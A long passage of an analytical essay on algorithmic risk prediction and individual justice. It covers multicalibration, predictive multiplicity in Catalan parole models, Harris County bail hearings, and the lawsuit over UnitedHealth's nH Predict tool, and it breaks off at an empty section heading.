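A model is calibrated if its predictions match what happens on average. Among people with a predicted risk of 30 percent, for example, about 30 percent should have the outcome. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a model can easily meet this standard while ignoring differences within a group. Suppose half the residents of a poor neighborhood have a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan and the other half have a 30 percent chance. A lender that assigns all of them 60 percent is perfectly calibrated for the neighborhood, but it makes the more reliable half look much riskier than they are.

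Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. For each group S in the collection and each predicted value v:

| (share of people in S with prediction v who have the outcome) − v | ≤ α

Here α is the permitted error, which *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) sets at 0.05 in an example. If a model assigns some Latine patients a 63 percent chance that their tumors are malignant, between 58 and 68 percent of those patients must have malignant tumors. The same condition must hold for Black and Asian patients, and at every other level of risk.

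The groups can overlap, and they need not involve race or sex. If "residents who have held a job for five years" is in the collection, the lender can no longer judge those residents by the neighborhood average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that developers can make an existing model multicalibrated without making it less accurate overall. Doing so would answer some complaints about COMPAS, such as the lack of a test on Wisconsin's population.

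However, the guarantee covers only groups that are large enough to measure and that a computer can identify from the recorded data, not individuals. Extending it to every possible group would require perfect predictions, which a limited sample can't support.

Multicalibration also does not determine what number Pike should get. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) note in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two models can fit the data equally well across a large collection of groups and still differ widely in their predictions for individuals. Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration tells you "how many events will occur, without telling you which ones."

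### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about the same accuracy give different predictions for the same person. It can happen even when developers train two models on the same data, according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), because training usually involves some randomness. If the board would have released Pike using one model but keeps her in prison using another that is about as accurate, she is in prison because of a choice of model that had nothing to do with her.

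How often this happens varies widely. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to read medical images. The models in each batch of 50 differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their batch. Yet the share of images on which models in the same batch disagreed ranged from 1.2 percent, for one set of blood cell models, to 50 percent, for one set of breast ultrasound models. For some of those patients, the diagnosis would have depended on the random starting values.

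The problem was milder in a study of prisoners in Catalonia, where a tool called RisCanvi has informed decisions about parole and prison conditions since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of more than 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models with similar accuracy. The models weighted the inputs quite differently, but two chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people. All 78 agreed for nearly 70 percent of people, and most of the rest had scores close to the cutoff.

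The same measure can be calculated for one person. If 60 of the 78 models classify a man as likely to reoffend and 18 do not, then 60 × 18 = 1,080 of the 3,003 possible pairs classify him differently, so his agreement rate is 64 percent. A court that saw only one of the 60 would not know how much his classification depended on which model was used.

Roth and colleagues think that people who accept the same data can resolve large disagreements between their models. Suppose model A assigns 2,000 people a 50 percent risk of reoffending, model B assigns them a 30 percent risk, and 640 of them (32 percent) reoffend. Model A is clearly wrong about this group, so its developers lower those predictions by 18 points, which makes the model more accurate. The developers then look for another large group on which the models differ and repeat the process. Roth and colleagues prove that the process ends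 fairly quickly, with two models that nearly agree about nearly everyone.

After correction by this method, a model may no longer be as simple as a short list of points that a prisoner could check for himself. The 2026 paper *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* offers a faster procedure that starts with the pairs of models that disagree most, but it gives up some accuracy to make the models agree. That seems bad for anyone whose original prediction was right.

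The 78 models can also agree about Pike and all be wrong, for instance if none of them has an input for a job offer. And some disagreement will remain. Roth and colleagues consider Kasey, a man among the last 1 percent of people about whom the models differ. They suggest giving such people more expert attention or using the prediction that favors them, which is practical for an institution because there are so few of them. In Catalonia, this policy would have applied to nearly a third of the prisoners.

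### Declining to predict

The software could also report how uncertain a prediction is and return no prediction when the uncertainty is too great, which engineers call abstention. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this by combining two, five or ten models and accepting a prediction only if all of them agreed. Images on which the models disagreed would go to a doctor. The accepted predictions were generally more accurate and, in most cases, depended less on which models the researchers had picked, but fewer patients received one. Abstention also didn't catch the errors that all the models shared, which sometimes occurred on chest X-rays.

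A hospital can abstain because a radiologist is available to read the scan. Other institutions have a default that takes effect if nobody acts. Unless someone else makes the decision, Pike stays in prison if a parole board declines to predict what she will do, and an applicant gets no loan if a lender declines to predict, so abstention amounts to a refusal for both.

### Facts the model has no input for

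The changes so far all work within a fixed set of inputs. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that no such model can deliver what lawyers mean by individual justice, because everyone with the same inputs gets the same output. However long the form is, the model equates a person with her answers. Cen and Raghavan make a related point about judges, who can revise their view on learning that a defendant has children to support, while most models can't take in a fact that was missing from their training data. (A language model can read a letter about anything, which raises problems of its own.)

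An institution could let people submit such facts and adjust the prediction. The difficulty is deciding by how much. Pike's table gives a 34 percent chance that she will violate parole, or odds of 34 to 66. The standard way to update odds is to multiply them by a ratio that says how common the new fact is among people who violate parole compared with people who don't:

new odds = old odds × ratio

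If job offers like hers are half as common among violators as among non-violators, the ratio is 0.5 and her risk falls to about 20 percent. A ratio of 0.8 puts her risk at 29 percent, below the board's limit of 30, while a ratio of 0.9 puts it at 32 percent, above the limit. No one has data on job offers from sisters, so the board would have to guess the ratio, and its guess would decide the case. Accepting new facts makes the decision depend more on Pike, but it also means the board again relies on the unmeasured generalizations that Frederick Schauer warned about.

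The last option is to refer the case to someone with discretion. Binns sees this as one reason to keep a human in the process, who can examine information that the model lacks and consider mitigating circumstances. Singh and Castillo also favor it, citing research that found assessments of reoffending were most accurate when trained professionals followed a structured method but could overrule the tool.

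Referral works only if the reviewer pays attention and others follow her decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that issued alerts for 18 percent of patients and still missed 67 percent of those who had the condition. Staff who receive that many alerts may stop taking them seriously. In an earlier trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended job programs for unemployed people. In Catalonia, according to press reports that Singh and Castillo cite, evaluation teams lowered some prisoners' RisCanvi scores and gave their reasons, but prosecutors quoted the original high scores when opposing release.

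### How sure is sure enough?

Cen and Raghavan do not say how certain a decision-maker must be before she imposes a given harm. Decision theory supplies a simple rule. Let p be the probability of the feared outcome, B the benefit of preventing it, and C the cost of harming someone who would not have caused it. Imposing the harm brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it does more good than bad if pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, the rule is to impose the harm only if:

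p > C / (C + B)

Pike's board refuses parole when the predicted risk of a violation is above 30 percent. In effect, it gives preventing a violation a weight of 70 and avoiding needless detention a weight of 30, since 30 / (30 + 70) = 0.3. That is hard to defend if the violation might be a missed appointment. If the two were equally important, the threshold would be 50 percent and the board would release Pike. If holding someone needlessly were ten times as bad as failing to prevent a violation, the threshold would be about 91 percent.

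With the board's own values and a 34 percent risk, refusing Pike is slightly better, by (0.34 × 70) − (0.66 × 30) = 4 points. But the 34 percent comes from only 200 earlier prisoners, so its margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, and the true rate for the group could easily be below 30 percent. This uncertainty does not by itself change the answer, because the result rises in a straight line with the risk. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the average is still 4 points.

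Epistemic uncertainty gives the board a reason to find out more. Suppose that half the prisoners in Pike's group have a job and a home waiting, and 20 percent of them violate parole, compared with 48 percent of the others. A hearing would reveal which half she is in. The board would release the first half, for a result of zero, and refuse the second, for (0.48 × 70) − (0.52 × 30) = 18 points. The average is 9 points, compared with 4 without a hearing, so the board should hold the hearing if its burden is less than 5 points per applicant. If no discoverable fact separated the prisoners, the remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric, which p already includes, and a hearing would not improve the forecast.

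The board could also be more cautious and refuse parole only if the whole plausible range is above the threshold. Pike's range runs from about 27 to 41 percent, which includes the 30 percent threshold, so the board would release her. The range could instead come from comparing models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes the prediction range, the spread of probabilities that a set of good models gives for one person. If it ran from 25 to 45 percent for Pike, the board would again release her under this rule.

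By the board's own values, this caution loses an average of 4 points for each prisoner like Pike. If the board released 100 such prisoners, about 34 would violate parole and 66 would avoid being held needlessly. A board might accept that loss because it thinks it should be sure before it harms someone. Cen and Raghavan want something close to this requirement, but it does not follow from the formula.

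Höltgen explains in his paper why the formula suits an institution better than the person it judges. He argues that no event has a single true probability. Every probability comes from a method that describes the situation selectively and turns that description into a number. The doctors who told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer had presumably described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Such numbers can still guide decisions well. Höltgen proves that if they are calibrated among cases with the same stakes, the policy with the higher expected total will also produce the higher actual total.

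The proof requires predictions that are accurate separately for people with different amounts to lose. If prison does more harm to a single parent, C is higher for her, and the board needs a model that is calibrated for single parents. The proof also concerns the total over many decisions. Over thousands of hearings, a board's mistakes in one direction can offset its mistakes in the other, but Pike has only one hearing.

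### Who pays for caution

Giving one person the benefit of the doubt can put someone else at risk. Singh and Castillo tested a policy that assigns each prisoner the lowest risk score he gets from any of their models. They defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant, and add that prisoners rarely know enough about a scoring formula to contest it.

Their test covered 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent returned to prison for a new crime within five years. The published error rates imply that the policy would have wrongly labeled about 371 people as future reoffenders, compared with an average of about 574 for single models from the first stage of the project. But it would also have missed about 170 people who did reoffend, compared with 93 for the single models. The policy was more accurate overall than the single models, and the current tool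 missed far more reoffenders, about 460. Some of the 77 additional reoffenders the policy would have missed presumably had victims. Singh and Castillo describe the policy as resolving doubt at the institution's expense, but much of the harm would fall on those victims.

Cen (2022) wrote in an earlier version of the proposal, *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, that the right does not reduce the attention owed to other people or to the decision-maker's costs. That leaves open how to weigh these considerations. Parole has a clear default because the state imposes the harm, but child protection has no such default. If a model flags a family as dangerous, presuming that the parents are exceptions may leave a child with someone who beats her. If it rates the family as safe, presuming that the child is an exception may lead officials to break up a good home. Both the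 parents and the child can claim the right, so officials can't use it alone to decide which of them to protect.

Another objection is that nobody can identify the exceptions in advance. Cen and Raghavan accept this, since an institution that knew who they were could correct the model. The institution may not identify them later either. If many welfare agencies use a model that wrongly classifies someone as a likely fraudster, she never receives the benefits that would have let her prove otherwise, and developers may train the next model on records that leave her out.

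An institution can't rule out that Pike is an exception, so the presumption that she is one makes more sense as a burden of proof. Courts presume that every defendant is innocent even if most defendants are guilty, because the presumption determines who has to produce the evidence. The proposal would likewise make the board show that its table is good enough to justify keeping her in prison.

But any fault she finds in the table will apply to everyone with the same inputs. If a margin of 7 points is too wide to justify refusing Pike, it is too wide to justify refusing anyone in her group, so the right produces a stricter rule for all of them. That may be a considerable improvement, but better models or a higher threshold could achieve it without anyone meeting her. To distinguish Pike from the rest of her group, the board has to learn something about her that isn't in the table, and someone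 needs the authority to act on it.

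## Individual bail hearings in Harris County, Texas

Since 2019, magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston, have held individual bail hearings for people charged with the more serious misdemeanors. These hearings replaced a schedule of preset bail amounts. Magistrates can learn facts about a defendant that no table contains, and they have the authority to act on them. Researchers have since tried to measure how often the details of a case change a magistrate's decision.

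### The price list

In May 2016 police arrested Maranda ODonnell, a 22-year-old with a four-year-old daughter, for driving with an invalid license. Her bail was $2,500. The *Memorandum and Opinion Approving the Proposed Consent Decree and Settlement Agreement*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, opens with a statement in which she said she lived paycheck to paycheck and that nobody had asked whether she could afford bail.

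The county's misdemeanor judges used a schedule to set bail amounts in advance. According to Manchanda and colleagues, bail started at $500 and rose in $500 steps depending on the charge and the person's criminal record. Anyone who could pay went home within hours. The rest appeared by video before a hearing officer for a minute or two, almost always without a lawyer.

The officers were legally free to depart from the schedule, but they followed it in 88.9 percent of cases, according to the findings in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Consent Decree* (2019). When they changed the amount, they raised it about two times in three, so they lowered it for roughly one defendant in 27. They ignored defendants who tried to speak, or shouted them down. The court found that they treated the schedule as a "nearly irrebuttable presumption," and it did not believe their claims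 of careful case-by-case consideration. These defendants gained very little from discretion, which is nearly all that the US Supreme Court required in Jones v. Mississippi.

About 40 percent of people arrested for misdemeanors stayed in jail until their cases ended, and around 85 percent of those pleaded guilty at their first appearance before a judge. The median case lasted 3.2 days for people in jail and 120 days for people who got out on bond. An innocent person who couldn't pay bail could therefore go home sooner by pleading guilty than by fighting the charge.

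### What the consent decree requires

ODonnell and two others sued on behalf of everyone in their position, and in 2017 Judge Lee Rosenthal ruled that the county's practice was unconstitutional. Voters replaced the misdemeanor judges the next year. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *O'Donnell v. Harris County*, the new judges dropped the appeal and worked with the plaintiffs on a new rule. In November 2019 Rosenthal approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce.

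Under the decree, the county must promptly release most people it arrests for misdemeanors, without a hearing or upfront payment. Six categories of people instead receive what Harris County calls a "prompt individualized bail hearing," which must take place within 48 hours. They are people accused of domestic violence, repeat drunk driving, or violating a protective order or bond condition, and people arrested while on pretrial release, while under community supervision, or after losing an earlier bond.

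A public defender represents the defendant at the hearing. The magistrate chooses between a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, and a secured bond, which requires money before release. To impose a secured bond, she must find clear and convincing evidence that the defendant may flee or endanger someone, and give her reasons aloud or in writing. She does not have to give reasons for a personal bond. A judge can review her decision on the next business day.

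The plaintiffs complained that hearing officers were not considering individuals, but the remedy for most people was a rule requiring automatic release. Only 23.2 percent of misdemeanor cases fell into the six categories in 2025, according to Garrett, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Pretrial Reform in Harris County*, the ninth report of the team that monitors the decree for the court. Defendants were released before trial in about half of cases in 2015 and in roughly 80 percent since 2019. The share who faced a new criminal case within a year stayed at about 23 percent, but the share of bonds that failed within a year rose from 17 percent in 2015 to 25 percent in 2024. Still, automatic release protected many people whom hearing officers would previously have jailed, much as the ban on executing juveniles protects defendants without anyone assessing their maturity.

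In 2025 four of Harris County's sixteen misdemeanor judges proposed that magistrates review every case. Garrett and colleagues objected that this would affect almost 28,000 cases a year in which people now qualify for automatic release. Those people would probably have spent longer in jail while they waited for an individual review.

### The attempt to end the decree

In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in a similar case from Dallas that federal courts should have left ODonnell's complaint to the state courts. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton and the same four judges then asked Rosenthal to end the decree, which the other twelve judges support. On August 26, two of three Fifth Circuit judges ordered Rosenthal to rule on the argument about state courts well before the November 3 election (*In re Honorable Paula Goodhart*, 2026). The plaintiffs asked the US Supreme Court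 to intervene in a *Corrected Emergency Application* (2026).

On October 5 Rosenthal refused to end the decree, holding that Paxton and the judges had waited too long after the 2023 ruling (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). Compliance with the decree is uneven. In March the monitors reported recurring violations, including cases in which judges revoked the bonds of people who did not yet have a lawyer. The county had no system for catching such errors, and the monitors had one year left in their term.

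### Fitting a formula to each magistrate

Manchanda and colleagues, two of whom belong to the monitoring team, asked whether a simple formula could reproduce the magistrates' decisions. They started with cases from January 2020 to January 2025 that did not qualify for automatic release. They then excluded about 34,600 cases in which a magistrate had approved release on paper without a full hearing, and others with missing data or complications such as a hold from another authority. That left 22,361 cases and 21 magistrates with enough cases to study. Magistrates had set a secured bond in 82.5 percent of the remaining cases, but this share would have been much lower if the paper releases had been included.

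The formulas were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a made-up example, the first question might be whether the defendant has more than two earlier warrants. If so, the tree predicts a secured bond. If not, the next question is whether he is under 25, and so on, for at most five questions.

Many different trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, as the 78 models in the Catalan prison study did. The researchers therefore used software that lists every tree scoring within about 1 percent of the best. One magistrate had seven such trees and another had 1,188. If all of these trees wrongly predicted the magistrate's decision in a case, the researchers called that case unexplainable. Unexplainable cases made up 2 to 33 percent of the total for individual magistrates and about 18 percent overall, or roughly 4,000 cases.

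The researchers then set those cases aside and fitted a new decision tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 percent of those decisions. This is the main evidence that the magistrates behave like algorithms.

The 85 percent figure makes the magistrates look more formulaic than they are, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that such trees get wrong. Before the removal, the best tree for Judge 4 matched 66 percent of that magistrate's cases, and afterward a new tree matched 92 percent. For Judge 16, the match rose from 83 to 92 percent. Someone who knew nothing about the defendants and guessed "secured bond" every time would be right in 82.5 percent of all cases. The trees do more than guess the common outcome, since the researchers weighted both outcomes equally, and Judge 4's tree predicted both personal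 and secured bonds well. A few recorded facts do seem to predict most decisions.

The magistrates also use different formulas. Age was among the 15 most important facts for all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants was for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among them for 12, though that does not show that those magistrates consciously considered race or whether it counted for or against the defendant.

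### The cases no good tree explained

The researchers read the hearing records for 100 of the unexplainable cases and found a reason in every one. Some of the reasons were clerical errors. On one form, the magistrate had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond, so the database recorded a personal bond although she had argued against it in her comments.

In other cases the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant, who had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, received a personal bond. From his record, a decision tree could not distinguish him from a man who doesn't come to court.

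The remaining decisions depended on details the database did not record. Two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate required a secured bond. The county could record the severity of an assault, and a better decision tree could then use it. It would be harder to anticipate the need to record that a defendant was in another jurisdiction's jail on the day of the hearing.

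The study does not report how many of the 100 cases fell into each group, so the 18 percent can't be used to estimate how often magistrates responded to a defendant's circumstances. Some of those decisions only look unusual because someone filled in a form incorrectly. If the 100 were a random sample, as many as 3 percent of the others could still lack any such explanation. Finding a reason in the file also doesn't prove that the magistrate acted on it. To test that, the researchers would have had to read a similar number of files from cases that the trees predicted correctly. Many of those files probably also mention a lost job or an especially ugly assault, even though the magistrate did what the tree predicted.

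Thomas (2026), in *In a Cash Bail System, Justice Depends on Your Bank Account*, describes a client in a small Texas county about 100 miles from Houston. The jail's intake sheet recorded that he had answered "no" to questions about suicide, alcohol and drugs, although he has a severe intellectual disability and cannot speak. A magistrate set a $10,000 bond for a nonviolent misdemeanor while a doctor's report that he was unfit for trial sat in the county's files. The prosecutor moved to dismiss the case as soon as Thomas told him about the man's condition. Everyone involved had the authority to treat the man as an exception, but for weeks nobody with that authority knew he was one.

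### Similar cases before different magistrates

To measure consistency, Manchanda and colleagues compared a case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases had the same outcome 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate decided them and about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did, a rate the researchers call close to random guessing.

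That comparison needs care. If 82.5 percent of cases end in a secured bond, two cases picked at random will end alike 71 percent of the time:

0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71

If 71 percent is the benchmark, the magistrates are barely consistent with themselves and disagree with one another more often than chance would produce. Guessing would give 50 percent only if the matched cases were split about evenly between the two outcomes, and the researchers do not explain how they balanced the cases.

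The 76 percent figure is also partly a product of the method. The unexplainable cases, in which a magistrate had departed from her own pattern, had already been removed. The magistrates also saw slightly different mixes of cases. Software identified the magistrate from the facts of a case 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent expected by chance. Finally, cases counted as "similar" if their database records were similar, and the records of the two assaults above look nearly identical.

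Still, some of the disagreements are too large to dismiss. The researchers ran the trees for Judges 4 and 7 on the same cases. The two sets of trees made opposite predictions in 305 of the 326 cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger, was accused of assaulting a family member and had at most one earlier warrant. No two magistrates decided the same case, so these are predictions of what each would have done, but they suggest that such a defendant's release could depend on which magistrate was on duty.

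### The broken leg

We can't tell from the predictability of the magistrates' decisions whether they were right to depart from their usual patterns when they did. Psychologists have argued about such departures since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the movies that night. If we learn that the professor has just broken his leg, it would be unreasonable to stick with the formula. The case of the man who missed court because he was in custody was exceptional in the same way.

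Meehl did not think such cases justified trusting experts over formulas in general. He reviewed about 20 comparisons, and in all but one the formula predicted about as well as the expert or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Experts were clearly better in only eight, and formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Compared with formulas, experts did worse when they had interviewed the person, which weakens the argument that hearings are valuable because they improve forecasts.

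A broken leg is rare and easy to verify, and it plainly keeps people away from the movies. Most of what a magistrate hears is less decisive. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. A magistrate may treat a defendant's nervous manner as equally strong evidence even if it predicts nothing.

### Do judges know something the model doesn't?

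This is difficult to test with bail decisions because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed the problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others but see similar defendants. Their data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

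Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Researchers know how the lenient judges' 90 behaved. They can use a model to pick the ten riskiest of those 90 to jail, count the missed court dates among the remaining 80, and compare that with the count for the strict judges' 80. If the model's group missed fewer, the model picked whom to jail better than the strict judges did.

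The model used each defendant's charge, criminal record and age. In a simulation, releasing defendants according to its risk ranking cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

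The judges might have noticed something about those defendants that was missing from the model's data. To check, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges using only recorded facts, and found that releasing people by its ranking worked better than the judges' real decisions. Whatever else the judges were responding to, whether a defendant's appearance or their own mood, seems on the whole to have made their forecasts worse. This weakens the claim to individualized judgment, because facts peculiar to a defendant would have influenced the judges through those responses.

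In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in a large American city who saw a risk tool's recommendation and could override it. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how each judge's overrides compared with following the tool at the same rate of release. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the tool. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the tool lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events.

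By contrast, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reported that in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing a judge a risk tool's recommendation did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool would have made them less accurate. The tool was a short points score, far cruder than the New York model, so the results may not conflict. Whether a judge's discretion improves on a prediction depends on the judge and on how good the prediction is.

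How well judges appear to predict risk also depends on what they are trying to do. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines a Virginia program that began statewide in 2002 to keep the least risky quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones, but they used the scores less over time. They were also lenient toward young defendants with high scores, so Stevenson and Doleac warned that earlier studies may have mistaken leniency for poor prediction. The warning applies less to New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

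### A hearing or a private rule

If a decision tree with a few questions predicts most of a magistrate's decisions, a defendant may wonder what the hearing was for. The magistrate's ability to decide otherwise does not show that the defendant received individualized judgment, because the old hearing officers had the same ability when they told defendants to be quiet.

A defendant can be treated as an individual even if his particulars don't change the result. A magistrate can listen carefully to a man with an ordinary record and story and reach the usual result, which a decision tree will predict. It would be odd to say that the man was wronged because his case was typical.

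A better test is whether the magistrate would have decided differently if the relevant facts had been different. Court data can't show this for a single defendant, but they provide some evidence about magistrates. If cases are assigned more or less at random, unusual facts that justify departing from a statistical prediction should appear about equally often on every docket. A magistrate with 2 percent unexplainable cases is then probably missing some of these exceptions, and one with 33 percent may be seeing exceptions that aren't there. This evidence is weak because the dockets differed somewhat, and a magistrate who sets a secured bond for nearly everyone would also have few unexplainable cases.

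By this test the decree improved the hearings. A defendant now has a lawyer to point out facts that a general rule would miss, and a magistrate who wants a secured bond has to give reasons that a judge can review. But the decree did nothing to make magistrates use the same starting point when setting bail. The old schedule was harsh, but it was public and the same for everyone. A magistrate's private rule is also a generalization, and because it is unpublished, it fails Renée Jorgensen's condition that people know in advance which features count against them. A defendant's bail can depend on which magistrate hears the case, just as a prisoner's parole can depend on which of two equally good models the board bought.

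The county could publish a common starting point and let magistrates depart from it if they give reasons. The evidence on overrides suggests that many departures would make the forecasts worse, so it matters whether they favor release. The decree favors release by requiring reasons only for a secured bond, much as capital law favors mercy. Leaning toward release may harm people outside the courtroom, since more than half of the cases in the six categories involve alleged assaults on, or threats against, relatives or partners.

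## Insurance coverage decided by algorithm: Medicare Advantage

When a health insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing care, she usually never meets the doctor responsible, whereas a defendant in Harris County can at least speak to the magistrate who sets his bail. She may suspect that no doctor was involved. Patients have sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in the US Medicare Advantage program, alleging that it used a statistical prediction to make these decisions. The company denies it, and no court has yet decided who is right.

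### How a plan decides when to stop paying

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. About half of enrollees are in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount for each person they cover. An insurer therefore generally makes more money when its members use less care.

Insurers may require approval before treatment starts (prior authorization) or check during treatment whether the patient still needs it. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, defends these reviews as a way to contain costs and "protect beneficiaries from receiving unnecessary care" (CMS 2023).

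The lawsuit mostly concerns skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. Medicare covers care there only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in such a facility.

The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed nH Predict, a tool that works much like the Illinois parole tables. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long she will need care and when she should go home.

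The earlier patients' stays may also reflect insurers' decisions. If some patients left on day 17 because their coverage ended, the database would record a 17-day stay whether or not they had recovered, and the tool would tend to predict short stays for later patients.

### What the patients allege

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, he spent a month in a nursing facility without exercise, then started physical therapy once the bones had begun to heal. UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from July 1 to July 20, then stopped, telling him that more days were "not medically necessary." His therapist's notes recorded paralysis and weakness. He lost an appeal, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The company admits the dates of coverage but denies failing to review his records.

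The patients allege that managers told employees to keep nursing stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict projected, and disciplined or fired those who deviated. On a 20-day stay, 1 percent is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, employees would have more room for an unusual case, but an employee who allowed one patient ten extra days would have to offset them with shorter stays for others.

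The complaint also says the tool has a 90 percent error rate, because over 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed. That does not follow, since an appeal tests the denial, not the prediction. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most. The complaint puts the share who appeal at 0.2 percent, a figure from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. If that rate applied here, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. UnitedHealth says the 90 percent figure seems to describe the whole market. Several of the patients suing lost their own appeals to independent reviewers.

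Better evidence comes from a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. But naviHealth supplied both the reviewers and the software, so the increase does not show which was responsible.

Five members of another insurer, Humana, made similar allegations about the same tool in *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023).

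### What the company answers

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities and can approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The medical director reviews the patient's clinical information individually and, the company says, does not rely on nH Predict.

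Coordinators do use the tool to prepare for a patient's discharge and to help set the dates on which they will review her case. So even on the company's account, the prediction could affect who loses coverage. Suppose that whenever reviewers look at a patient who still needs care, there is a 10 percent chance that they wrongly end her coverage. If she has one review, her risk is 10 percent. If a short predicted stay leads to three reviews, and the errors are independent, her risk is:

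1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27 percent

The medical directors could be unaware of the prediction and her risk would still be higher because of it.

### What the court has decided

In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the patients' seven claims. The Medicare Act overrides state law on subjects that federal Medicare standards already cover, so he dismissed the claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes, which he read as requiring reasonable standards for "prompt, individualized evaluation of insurance claims."

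Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and a court does not need to apply Medicare's standards to decide whether the company kept that promise. The case is therefore now about whether people or software made the decisions, rather than whether UnitedHealth gave enough weight to each patient's circumstances.

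The patients also say they would not have enrolled, or would have paid less, if they had known how the company reviewed claims. That argument could cover someone whose care the company was right to end, because she too paid for a doctor's decision and, if the allegation is true, did not get one. Her complaint resembles that of a benefits claimant who wants a hearing even if it would not change the result.

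On March 9, 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company may withhold the source code and underlying data. The court postponed deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

The patients want to sue on behalf of everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth objects that their claims involve "highly individualized facts and circumstances," the kind of facts it is accused of ignoring. The objection has some force because each patient's medical needs were different, but all of them allege the same practice. If they had to sue separately, they might face Warren McCleskey's problem of using statistics about many cases to show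 what happened in one.

As of mid-September, Georgetown Law's list of major filings included no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action or on who is right. A *Minute Entry* (2026) gave the patients until October 14 to disclose their expert witnesses. Three of the patients named in the 2024 complaint had since died, and their estates had replaced them.

### What the federal rule requires

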